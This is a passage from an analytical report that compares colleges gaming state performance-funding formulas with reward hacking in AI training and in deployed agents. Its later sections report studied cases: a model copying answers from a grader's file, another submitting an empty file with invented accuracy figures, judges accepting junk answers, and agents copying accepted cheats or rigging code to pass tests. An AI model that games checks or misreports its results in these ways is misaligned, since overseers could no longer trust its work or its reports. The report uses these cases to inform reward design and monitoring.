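| Intake adjustment | Selecting students on recorded characteristics | Reasoning only | Selecting on unrecorded ones; misclassifying students |
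| Paired measures | Raising one measure at the expense of the other | Reasoning only; the Texas version is still a proposal | Easier grading, which raises both |

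## Checks that stand outside the formula

Most of these designs do not prevent easier grading, because the state still relies on the college to certify that its students have passed. An outside check removes that reliance. If a testing company writes and marks an exam, a professor who lowers the pass mark in a course raises the number of graduates but not their exam scores.

In the small model of a college, suppose an outside check responds only to real improvement, so it equals e1. As the stake rises from 1 to 5, the paid measure rises from 5 to 9 while the check stays at 4. The state still can't observe the gaming, but it can see that only the paid measure is rising and ask why.

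This works because the college has no reason to influence the check. It would have one if its funding depended on exam scores. For example, suppose 100 graduates average 150 points and the weakest 10 average 132. The college could raise its average to 152 by excusing those 10 from the exam, although nobody would have learned more.

A check without consequences has problems too. Students may not try hard on an exam that doesn't count, and a college has little to fear from a bad result that nobody acts on. An overseer could investigate bad results instead of paying for each point, so the college would gain less from small increases.

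### Tennessee's quality-assurance program

When Tennessee adopted its base model in 2010, it moved retention and graduation into the new formula and kept its 1979 program as a separate check. According to the Tennessee Higher Education Commission's *2010-2015 Performance Funding Quality Assurance* (2010), the old program would "focus entirely on quality assurance". Through it, a college could earn up to 5.45 percent on top of its operating budget. The main formula distributes far more money. Tennessee is one of only four states that put more than 80 percent of their college funding into such a formula, according to SCORE (2025), a Tennessee education nonprofit.

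The program scores each college out of 100 points, and the state revises the standards about every five years. For universities, the points have changed as follows:

| Standard | 2010–15 | 2015–20 | 2020–25 | 2026–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-education exam | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Exams in the major, including licensing exams | 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Accreditation and program reviews | 25 | 25 | 35 | 60 |
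| Surveys | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Use of assessments, later adult students, later equity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Student access and success | 25 | 25 | 20 | 0 |

The last column comes from the Tennessee Higher Education Commission's *QAF Overview* (2025). The commission approved the new standards in February 2026. Until then, part of the program gave colleges points for graduating students from chosen groups, much as the main formula did. Dropping those points makes the program more independent of the formula, but the state also dropped the only exam that covered graduates in every field.

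Under the 2010 rules, each college chose one of four commercial tests of general education and gave it to its graduating students, or to a representative sample at larger colleges. The state divided the college's average score by the national average for similar colleges and gave full marks for 100 percent. This method is lenient when the scale doesn't start at zero. If a test runs from 400 to 500 and the national average is 440, a college whose students all got the lowest possible score would reach 91 percent of the average and earn 10 of the 15 points. Colleges could also excuse students for "good cause", with documentation from their own chief academic officer.

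Colleges help write these standards. The Tennessee Higher Education Commission's *Quality Assurance Funding* (2020) lists nine advisory committee members, all from colleges or the systems that govern them. The committee recommended giving more points to accreditation because it demands rigor and resources, and some of the added points came from the general-education exam's share.

Exams in the major now carry twice as many points, but a college tests most majors only once in five years. Colleges also write some of the exams themselves. Under the 2010 rules, a college could write its own exam if no national one existed or if its professors thought the national one unsuitable. The state compared the results of these local exams with the college's earlier scores. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Quality Assurance Funding* (2026) schedules local exams through 2031 in communication,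 environmental science and civil engineering, among other majors.

The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Major Field Test Scores* (2026) reports exam results that a count of graduates would not show. From 2020 to 2025, psychology students averaged 434 against a comparison score of 500, and chemistry students averaged 143.4 against 147.5. Students in communication and environmental science, the majors with local exams, scored above their comparison figures. But a low score may reflect weak preparation before college or a course that covers different material, and some results are based on very few students (14 in mechatronics). Such exams help to detect easier grading, but they can also reward selective admission, since a university could raise its scores by admitting better-prepared students.

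Program reviews leave more to judgment, and their independence depends on the reviewers. Under the Tennessee Higher Education Commission's *2026-2031 Quality Assurance Funding Program Review Rubric* (2026), reviewers rate a graduate program on 30 standards. The state treats an average of two points per standard, or 60 points in total, as 100 percent, so a program with 54 points gets 90 percent.

The program pays out most of its money every year. Middle Tennessee State University earned 94, 89 and 94 points in the first three years of the 2020–25 cycle, according to the Tennessee Higher Education Commission's *2020-25 Quality Assurance Funding Summary of Points* (2024), and received between $5.4 million and $6.9 million a year. The university's *Quality Assurance Funding Program Points Awarded per Year* (2024) shows scores of 89 to 92 in the previous cycle. Five points are worth about 0.3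 percent of a college's operating budget, so the program probably puts little pressure on colleges either to game it or to improve.

No study appears to have tested whether the program protected standards. The interviews by Lahr and colleagues can't settle the question, because staff in Tennessee mentioned weaker standards at a rate between those in Ohio and Indiana, neither of which had kept its old program.

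Comparing the general-education scores with national averages could have helped, because it would remove changes that affected colleges everywhere. But researchers would need scores on the same test from before 2010. According to its *General Education Assessment*, the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga switched to its current test in 2010–11, just as the formula began.

The overseer also has to use what it collects. When commissioners approved the new standards, one asked for regular reports on how colleges were applying them, and another wanted at least one survey result used to recommend improvements, according to minutes in the Tennessee Higher Education Commission's *Spring Quarterly Meeting* (2026).

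### Florida's data audits

Florida regulation and state law require each university's chief audit executive to audit the data it reports for performance funding, or to have someone else do so, according to the Florida Board of Governors' *State University System of Florida Data Integrity Audits and Certifications Summary* (2024). The practice dates back to at least March 2015, when the University of Florida's auditor told its Board of Trustees that the university's controls were adequate (University of Florida Board of Trustees, 2015).

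The audits are annual. Florida Atlantic University's *Audit of University Performance Based Funding Data Integrity FY2025* (2025) examined whether the university's procedures ensured complete, accurate and timely data. The university's president and board chair rely on the audit when they sign a certification for the state, due by March 1, so they share responsibility for any false figure. *Performance-based Funding and Preeminence Metrics* (Raniga, 2025) reported on the University of Florida's submissions only three weeks after the audited year ended.

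The auditors usually work for the university that receives the money. They know its records well and can return every year at modest cost, but they may find it hard to report a problem that would cost their employer millions. The state would have a more independent check if its own auditors repeated part of the audit on a random sample of student records.

### London Metropolitan University

An English case shows how long a large error can last. The Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE) paid universities only for students who completed the year, which generally meant taking its final assessments. *Scandal of the students who never sat exams* (Hodges, 2009) reports that the council introduced this rule to reduce dropout. London Metropolitan University let students postpone assessments to the following year and counted them as having completed.

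London Metropolitan University reported that 2.3 percent of students failed to complete in 2006–07, while HEFCE put the figure at 30.6 percent (Newman, 2009, *FoI request opens can of worms over London Met's dropout rate*). In 2005–06, 803 students fell far short of completing, earning fewer than 30 of the usual 120 credits (Times Higher Education, *Nearly one third of London Met's class of 2006 failed to complete*). HEFCE told the university to repay £36.5 million for 2005–06 to 2007–08 over five years, and cut its 2008–09 grant by £15 million.

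HEFCE had found problems in the university's data from 2003–04, and its 2005 audit warned of a £5 million reduction in funding (Times Higher Education, *Management of London Met acted 'blindly', audit says*). But the scale of the problem became clear only in 2008, through detailed work on the 2005–06 data. The accounting firm KPMG reviewed the affair and concluded that the early three-day inspections could not have uncovered it, though more extensive testing might have (Newman, 2009, *Report points the finger at London Met*).

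A small sample of records would probably have been enough to reveal the errors. HEFCE's figures imply that about 27 percent of the students reported as completing in 2005–06 had not done so, so a random sample of 20 would have had only about a 0.2 percent chance of containing no errors. But an auditor would have had to compare each record with the student's assessments, using a definition of completion that both the university and HEFCE accepted, and they disagreed about the definition. The university said that HEFCE had approved its approach, which HEFCE denied.

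Hodges describes a Deloitte report that found senior staff knew by 2003 that the university's definition differed from HEFCE's. In 2004 a senior manager wrote that applying HEFCE's definition literally would be "disastrous for the university". David Melville, who led a separate inquiry, found that the university's leaders had discouraged or ignored criticism. He also thought HEFCE shared the blame, because many universities had found the rule confusing. The case involved a disputed rule and chaotic records as well as misreporting that suited the university.

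Melville added that ignoring the problem had deprived struggling students of support. Universities with similar students had reduced dropout by spending money to help them.

The vice-chancellor, who ran the university, resigned. The university planned to cut 550 jobs, according to *London Met was 'reassured' about non-completion threat* (Newman, 2009). About 53 full-time-equivalent posts were due for compulsory redundancy that summer. Many of the people harmed had not chosen how to report the data. HEFCE also changed its rule so that, from 2009–10, it paid for some students who finished only part of their planned year.

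Recovering an overpayment is a weak deterrent by itself. If an overseer catches half of all cases and recovers only the overpayment, a university that misreports keeps half the overpayment on average. To remove the gain, the overseer would have to add a penalty as large as the overpayment. If it caught only a quarter of cases, the penalty would have to be three times as large. *Funder's errors do not excuse London Met, audit finds* (Newman, 2009) reports that KPMG said HEFCE had "not fully explained" its decision not to reopen London Met's earlier returns.

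### Examinations, accreditation, wages and interviews

Other checks draw on evidence that a data audit doesn't cover:

| Check | What it can show | What it misses | Main cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exams | Whether graduates meet an outside standard | Most fields; students who never take the exam | Fees and preparation time | Months |
| Accreditation | Whether a program has adequate staff, courses and procedures | Gradual changes in grading | Staff time for reviews | Often years between full reviews |
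| State wage records | Whether former students earn more | Learning that doesn't raise pay; often work outside the state | Linking existing records | One to several years |
| Confidential interviews | Informal pressure and unrecorded decisions | How common a practice is | Researchers' time | Months to years |

Licensing exams come closest to a direct check on grading. Under the 2010 rules, Tennessee compared pass rates in engineering, health and teacher education with national rates every year. But the overseer can change an exam after complaints from the people the exam affects. Tennessee's licensure review committee agreed in October 2024 that a teaching assessment called edTPA no longer served candidates, according to the Tennessee State Board of Education's *Professional Assessments for Tennessee Educators Policy 5.105* (2025). Tennessee Firefly, a news site run by an advocacy group,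 reports that the state decided to remove the requirement after teacher-training programs complained that it created needless barriers. The programs may have been right, since an outside exam can also be a poor proxy. In May 2026 the board considered other ways for candidates who missed the minimum score to pass subject exams.

Accreditors are associations that review colleges or individual programs against published standards. The colleges under review often help to set those standards. The New England Commission of Higher Education's *2026 Standards for Accreditation* (2025) explains that the commission's members voted to endorse its new standards in December 2025. Accreditors can still impose limits that a state formula doesn't. In February 2026, Tennessee's higher-education director told commissioners that the state's regional accreditor did not allow a program capped at 90 credits to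 be called a bachelor's degree. That rule restricts use of the degree's name, but it doesn't control how hard each credit is to earn.

Wage records are hard for a college to falsify because employers report the pay. They could show whether the extra certificates colleges award lead to better jobs, but they stop being an independent check once funding depends on them. Tennessee may be moving toward tying funding to wages. *From Completion to Impact* (Guthrie and Jue, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the state approved changes to its main formula that favor credentials leading to "economic independence". If the state judges economic independence by graduates' pay, it will need another check on the formula.

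Interviews can reveal problems that never enter a database. Dougherty, Jones and colleagues kept their interviewees' names confidential in *Implementing Performance Funding in Three Leading States* (2014), which makes it safer to describe pressure from an employer. At London Met, staff had the crucial information about five years before HEFCE established the scale of the problem. Melville's inquiry later received more than 50 staff submissions. A confidential channel to HEFCE might have revealed some of this sooner, although the council would still have needed student records to calculate how much it had overpaid.

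### Whether the checks prevent gaming

There is much stronger evidence that these checks can detect problems than that they prevent them. HEFCE eventually uncovered the misreporting at London Met through audits and recovered money. But the university had already misreported for at least three years, and earlier audits hadn't stopped it.

Florida's audits might deter misreporting because universities know they will be audited every year. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare similar universities with and without audits, but Florida requires audits at every university. A clean audit can mean that the threat of an audit kept the university honest, that it would have reported accurately anyway, or that the auditor missed something.

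A little evidence from England suggests that audits don't strongly deter misreporting. Melville reported in late 2009 that HEFCE was still finding a "disappointingly high rate of error" in universities' completion figures, despite the attention the rule had received. But the London Met repayment may have been too recent to have much effect, and some universities still found the rule hard to apply. HEFCE had also decided to finish its current round of audits in 2010 instead of 2013. More frequent audits can find more errors even while universities are making fewer, so the number of errors found doesn't show whether the audits are working.

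## What the record implies for designing AI rewards

Developers of AI systems also reward a proxy, and they can change it far more often than a legislature rewrites a funding formula. No published study appears to compare college funding with AI rewards directly, so any lesson from college funding for AI is an inference. Such an inference is more reliable where the two cases are alike and where experiments on AI models support it.

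### How developers train a model on a reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and the training program makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well.

The score may come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It may also come from an AI judge that applies a list of criteria called a rubric, or from a program that checks the final answer to a math or coding problem. Even a checkable answer is a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a model that guesses correctly gets the same score as one that works out the solution.

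*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, as a state formula does if it pays as much for a short certificate as for a degree. In the second, the rule is reasonable but the environment has a bug or gap that lets the model avoid the task. Developers usually have to rewrite the reward to fix the first kind and repair the environment to fix the second.

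### Reward hacking in recent models

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek long tasks that they could solve honestly or by a shortcut. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to extract records from a large log, but it found a file belonging to the grader and copied the answers. In another, R1-Zero was supposed to build a machine-learning model. It read the program that would check its work, saw that the program never opened the model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

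DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, produced exploits in only 0.6 percent of runs. R1-Zero's later training relied much more on reinforcement learning. This is the most likely reason for the gap, though their later training also differed in other ways.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports 105 hacks in 646 sessions, in which 17 models each attempted 38 research tasks once. The instructions were to reach a passing score and did not mention cheating. Every model hacked at least three tasks.

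### How optimization goes too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimized harder against an imperfect reward. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large reward model supplied the "true" score instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized a language model against those smaller models. As optimization increased, the true score first rose and then fell.

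They measured optimization by d, the square root of a statistic (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that shows how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. When the model simply writes n answers and the reward model picks the best, the gain in the true score is:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here α reflects how fast the score improves at first and β how fast the improvement wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and falls to zero at d = 5. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the last d. The small model of a college produced the same rise and fall.

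Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Making the language model itself larger did not make overoptimization worse, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the gain. Their formula, which fits their experiments closely, is roughly:

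gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and K is how far the developer lets the trained model move from the original (d² in the earlier notation). When log M is smaller than K, extra optimization achieves nothing and may do harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41 percent. A developer with little data should optimize less, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom advise paying less on a noisy measure. Karwowski and colleagues likewise derived a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall in true reward.

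The same pattern has since appeared with AI judges and rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a cheap judge and had a stronger judge grade test answers every 20 steps. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72 percent. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which is why developers often don't train with one.

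### How far colleges resemble models

The argument from colleges to AI rests on three premises: overseers reward both colleges and models on a proxy, both can raise the proxy in whatever way is easiest, and the overseers see less than the party they reward. If all three hold, a reward design that encouraged colleges to game the proxy should also encourage models to game it.

A proxy determines the reward in both performance funding and AI training, but college leaders can decide whether the money is worth pursuing. Officials at Tennessee's leading university gave it little attention. In AI training, the training program changes the model whenever some answers score better than others. Most states also tie only a small share of their college funding to performance, whereas training on a reward often optimizes nothing else. The flat number of bachelor's degrees under performance funding is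 therefore a poor reason to expect models to respond weakly to their rewards.

Colleges and AI models can also both take the easy route, but what makes a route easy differs. A college weighs money, staff time and arguments with professors. Training can reinforce a trick only after the model has produced it and the scorer has accepted it, so the easiest trick is roughly the one rewarded most often. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) checked 174,760 answers from a small model and found only 19 that used any of 14 known tricks. When they trained that model without first teaching it the tricks, none took hold. A college president can plan a change that no college has tried, and more capable models may be more like the president in this respect. In Thaman's benchmark, 72 percent of the runs with an exploit included a written rationale for it.

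The comparison is weakest on what the overseer can see. College staff know things about their applicants and courses that never reach the state, whereas a developer can record every command a model runs and rescore every answer. But developers lack the money and skill to judge all the answers well. One of Lyu and colleagues' training runs produced 76,800 answers in about five hours, and a person who spent a minute on each would need 1,280 hours. A complete record may not help much on tasks too hard for the overseer to judge.

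These differences affect both how likely gaming is and how easily an overseer can deal with it:

| Difference | Gaming by AI | Study and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training tries thousands of answers in hours; colleges adjust over years | Likelier | Easier, since developers can repeat a run with one change |
| The reward often dominates training; college stakes were often small | Likelier | Easier, since developers can weaken the optimization or stop early |
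| Professors have professional norms, and colleges answer to several masters | Likelier, unless earlier training has made the model avoid exploits | Uncertain, since that training may fail on harder tasks |
| Training mostly amplifies what a model already does; colleges can plan ahead | Less likely for rare tricks | Easier, since developers can look for tricks beforehand |
| Developers can record and rescore everything; states see summaries | Less likely where a good check exists | Easier |

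The entry on professional norms is the hardest to judge. Several professors told Lahr and colleagues that they would resist lower standards. Some models behave as if they were similarly reluctant, but Thaman found that models that used almost no exploits on the standard tasks used more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses reward hacking only while they can still find an honest solution.

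### Price the cheapest route before setting the reward

A legislature could have found with a calculator, before it passed a formula, that paying the same for certificates and degrees would favor certificates.

Lyu and colleagues tested a comparable calculation for AI. Their judges sometimes accepted worthless answers to math problems, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each trick they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded uses to expect in one step of training:

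exposure = answers per step × share of answers using the trick × share of those the judge accepts

Suppose the model writes 256 answers per step. It uses one trick in 4 percent of its answers, and the judge accepts that trick 20 percent of the time, for an exposure of about 2 accepted answers per step. It uses a second trick in 0.5 percent of its answers, and the judge accepts that one 90 percent of the time, for an exposure of about 1.2. A developer who tested only the judge would fix its weakness to the second trick first, although training is more likely to exploit the first.

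At least one trick took hold in 12 of the main training runs. In all 12, the first trick to take hold had the highest exposure, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. Measuring how often the model used each trick took 4,000 sample answers, about 5 percent of the answers one run produces.

This is good direct evidence for the lesson, but it comes from one small model and a list of known tricks, and neither a developer nor a legislature can account for a trick that nobody has thought of. The researchers also had to plant the tricks, which made up about a quarter of the examples used to prepare the model. When they later reduced that share to between 3 and 3.8 percent, exposure still predicted the first exploit in all six runs.

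### Correct for difficulty, and check the hard tasks most

A college that is paid the same amount for every graduate can gain by admitting students who are more likely to graduate, but a model in training usually can't choose its tasks. Task difficulty still matters because models hack their rewards more when a task is hard to do as intended.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes tests of five models on three puzzles, each at five levels of difficulty. For example, the researchers made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses and the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks. The hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and puzzles. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, tricks took hold in training on hard problems but not on easy ones.

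The training method helps to explain their result. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is widely used, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. This already corrects for difficulty, much as an intake adjustment would for colleges. With eight answers and a share q accepted, each accepted answer receives a weight of:

√(7 × (1 − q) ÷ (8 × q))

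If the judge accepts 20 percent of answers to a hard question, the weight is about 1.9. If it accepts 64 percent of answers to an easy one, the weight is about 0.7. A trick that fools the judge therefore counts for more than twice as much on the hard question. Correcting for difficulty raises the reward for both real and fake success on hard tasks, so a developer who uses it should check those tasks most carefully. This advice follows from the arithmetic, but nobody appears to have tested it in training.

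An overseer comparing models also has to account for the tasks they were given, as a state comparing colleges has to account for their students. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* reports a hacking rate of 30.5 percent on tasks it classes as research pipelines and 2.9 percent on the rest. If two models both hacked at those rates, the first would hack on about 25 percent of tasks in a test where 80 percent are research pipelines, while the second would hack on about 8 percent in a test where 20 percent are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling rates from different studies for reasons like this.

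### Pair measures that fail in different ways

The Texas university proposal pairs persistence with credits, but easier grading would raise both. A second measure helps only if whatever inflates the first doesn't also inflate the second. If two judges each accept 10 percent of bad answers, requiring approval from both lets through only 1 percent when their mistakes are independent, but still 10 percent when they make the same mistakes.

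Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that weak and strong AI judges can fail in very similar ways. They trained models with a weak judge or a strong one and compared the results with the verdicts of three leading models. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions. For example, both gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion or merely mentioning the right topic.

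Even after training with the strong judge, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The same problem arises when a teacher neglects whatever the test leaves out, and a better judge can't solve it if the rubric omits what matters.

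These results are good evidence for using different kinds of measures to detect reward hacking. It is less clear whether the reward should include all of them. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies as a direction for research, but any measure included in the reward also becomes a target. Tennessee largely kept its quality program separate from its main formula, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends testing the finished model against human judgments that were not used in training.

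### Retire measures that nearly everyone passes

Hawaii's full payout and the first Texas earnings test, which nearly every credential passed, revealed little about which colleges were doing well.

Yang and colleagues' medical model had a similar problem. Over the last 200 training steps, it averaged 98 percent of the available reward, while its score from the stronger judge was below its peak. A question gives GRPO no training signal when all the answers to it receive the same score. When the scores are nearly the same, GRPO divides by their spread, which magnifies small differences that may have little to do with quality.

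Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, instead of retiring them, so that no single trick would earn reward every time. Leaving out half raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medical ones. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all criteria were kept. The training reward stayed at 96 to 98 percent, so the method helped without making the rubric harder to satisfy.

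The advice to retire saturated measures therefore rests only on analogy. Randomly omitting measures probably wouldn't carry over from AI training to college funding. A college that couldn't predict which results the state would pay for next year would have less reason to hire advisers, as the uncertainty over payments in Texas suggests.

### Expect effort to move when one route closes

The college evidence on this point is indirect. Universities responded to performance funding partly by becoming more selective, while open-admission colleges, which couldn't, sometimes awarded more certificates. No study tracked the same colleges to see whether they switched to another response after a state blocked one.

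Experiments on models come much closer. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one trick blocked, and some trick took hold in all four. In the two runs where they blocked the trick that had originally dominated, another appeared only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. In several runs, a trick that the judge accepted more readily also displaced the first one before training ended, without any repair.

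In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied the same process in simulated versions of social rules. They trained models to score well under a set of rules and closed each loophole the models found. In a longer test of 100 rounds, the models kept finding new loopholes. Some used the old mechanism, reworded to comply with the latest repair. Larger penalties mostly delayed the discovery of the first loophole.

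In Thaman's tests, simple repairs, such as removing the grader's files from the model's reach, cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs without reducing the number of tasks solved. These results do not necessarily contradict the previous point, because Thaman tested finished models and did not train them further in the repaired environment, so they had no chance to adapt. A developer can expect a repair to work well at first, but should test it again after more training.

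### Whether the comparison adds anything

A skeptic could accept all these lessons and still think the evidence from colleges is unnecessary. Studies of performance funding leave basic questions open because states chose their own policies, whereas AI researchers can train the same model twice and change only the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers give a judge a known bias and watch how a model learns to exploit it. The best-supported lessons, about estimating how hard the easiest route to a reward is and about how effort shifts, also rest mostly on experiments with models.

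Liu and colleagues argue that social rules resemble reward functions. In their simulations of real regulations, trained models rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that authorities had later closed. If models and people find the same gaps in the same rules, the history of people gaming rules is a useful guide to what models will do. But sampling many answers from the model without this training found 54 percent. The model may have already read about many of these loopholes, in which case the overlap is weaker evidence about how optimization works.

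The college record is probably less useful for predicting how models respond to a reward than for understanding how overseers behave. In the AI experiments, the judge never runs out of money, and closing a loophole requires no negotiation. Texas cut its premiums after colleges produced more results than it could pay for, and colleges there and in Tennessee helped write the standards that determined their own funding. AI developers face some of the same pressures, as when they save money by training with a judge that they know is worse but that costs a twentieth as much.

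The record of college funding can also provide ideas for experiments that nobody has run. To test whether retiring saturated measures helps, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same rubric and, halfway through, remove every criterion that nearly all answers satisfy from one copy's rubric. A stronger judge that played no part in training could then grade both copies' answers.

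## What the record implies for monitoring deployed AI systems

A reward that looked sound in training can still fail when a deployed model takes on tasks its developer never tried. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues distinguish auditing a model before release from monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterward. The college record bears mainly on monitoring, because researchers usually found signs of gaming in figures that colleges were already producing. Applying that record to AI is an inference here, as it was for rewards.

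An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as issuing refunds or editing code, with little human direction. Its weights are usually fixed once it is in use, so a performance measure can't change it the way a training reward does. The measure still matters if the company retrains the agent on its results, chooses between versions by their scores, or tells the agent how its work will be judged.

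### A support agent judged on closed tickets

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to answer customers and judges it by how many support tickets it closes. Each kind of evidence that pointed to gaming in colleges has a counterpart here:

| Evidence from colleges | What the company can track | What a change could show | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering students' test scores rose in Indiana | Share of hard tickets that the agent hands to staff | The agent is keeping the easy tickets | A new product has brought harder questions |
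| Certificates grew faster than degrees in Texas | Closures by type and per customer | The agent favors quick tickets or splits one problem into several | An outage has produced many similar tickets |
| First-generation enrollment, which formulas rarely rewarded, fell | Repeat contacts, refund errors, notes left for staff | Unrewarded work is getting worse | Customers have found it easier to write in |
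| States without the policy did about as well | The same figures for an older version of the agent | How much of the change came with the new version | Some customers dealt with both versions |
| Staff described pressure and workarounds | Complaints, and accounts from staff who take over tickets | Tricks that nobody thought to count | Dissatisfied people are likelier to speak up |

Unlike researchers studying colleges, the company can randomly assign customers to versions of the agent, so it doesn't need the parallel-trends assumption. It should randomize by customer rather than by ticket, because otherwise a customer whom the new version failed might write again and reach the old one.

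Say the company receives 100,000 tickets a month. It picks a new version because it closes more tickets, and leaves the old one serving a random tenth of customers. It also has people check a sample of closed tickets to see whether the problem was really solved. The results might look like this:

| Per 1,000 tickets received | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Handed to staff | 200 | 140 |
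| Closed by the agent | 720 | 850 |
| Closed, but the customer wrote again within two weeks | 58 | 128 |
| Closed and solved, according to the check | 648 | 612 |

The new version closes 18 percent more tickets than the old one, and passing hard tickets to staff doesn't explain the difference, because the new version hands over fewer. But it closes 238 tickets per 1,000 without solving them, compared with 72 for the old version. A company that tracked only repeat contacts would detect less than half of that increase, because many customers give up instead of writing again.

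Sample size also matters. If the company checks 200 closed tickets from each version and finds that the share solved fell from 90 to 72 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 points, so it can be confident that the share fell. It can't be confident that the new version solves fewer problems in total, because the estimated loss is 36 per 1,000 with a margin of about 61. It would have to check about 1,200 tickets from each version to have a good chance of detecting a loss that small.

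Before making the change, the company should also write down how many closures it expects. If the result is far above the forecast, as when Texas credentials exceeded what the state had budgeted for, that is a reason to check a sample early.

### More code and few extra releases

A gap between an early measure of work and the finished product doesn't always mean gaming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

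Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but put out only 30 percent more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. AI can write code quickly, but people still have to review it and prepare it for release. The researchers estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a single stage of production where the two count equally, that implies:

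output = [(X⁻³ + H⁻³) ÷ 2]^(−1/3)

X is the amount of code, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If X rises to 2.8, as it would with 180 percent more commits, output rises by only 24 percent. Even unlimited code could not raise output by more than 26 percent. The real process has several stages, so this example only illustrates how a bottleneck works.

A company that judged coding agents by commits would therefore greatly overestimate what it was getting, even if no agent was gaming the measure. It could tell a bottleneck from gaming by tracking what happens to the extra code. If reviewers are the bottleneck, finished code should pile up awaiting review. If the agents are padding their output, reviewers should reject more of it, or developers should later remove more of it. Similarly, in the marketplace figures, a growing share of new apps fail to reach even a modest audience, and Demirer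 and colleagues can't say whether those apps are poor or people haven't found them yet.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly have agents work in teams, where each can see the others' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on such teams, with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade rigging the code to pass and told agents to stop and report the problem if they couldn't finish honestly.

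Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared file that showed their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Telling agents about the measure could be enough to start the cheating. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated. In a comparison group of 68 team members who had an empty file and no such statement, only four cheated. None of these models were trained during the experiments, so a measure can encourage gaming through an agent's instructions alone.

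Catching a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. When the file included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would prevent this.

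Warnings worked best when they came early. When the file didn't label the cheat as accepted, a chat message from an honest agent reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. Once the file labeled it as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

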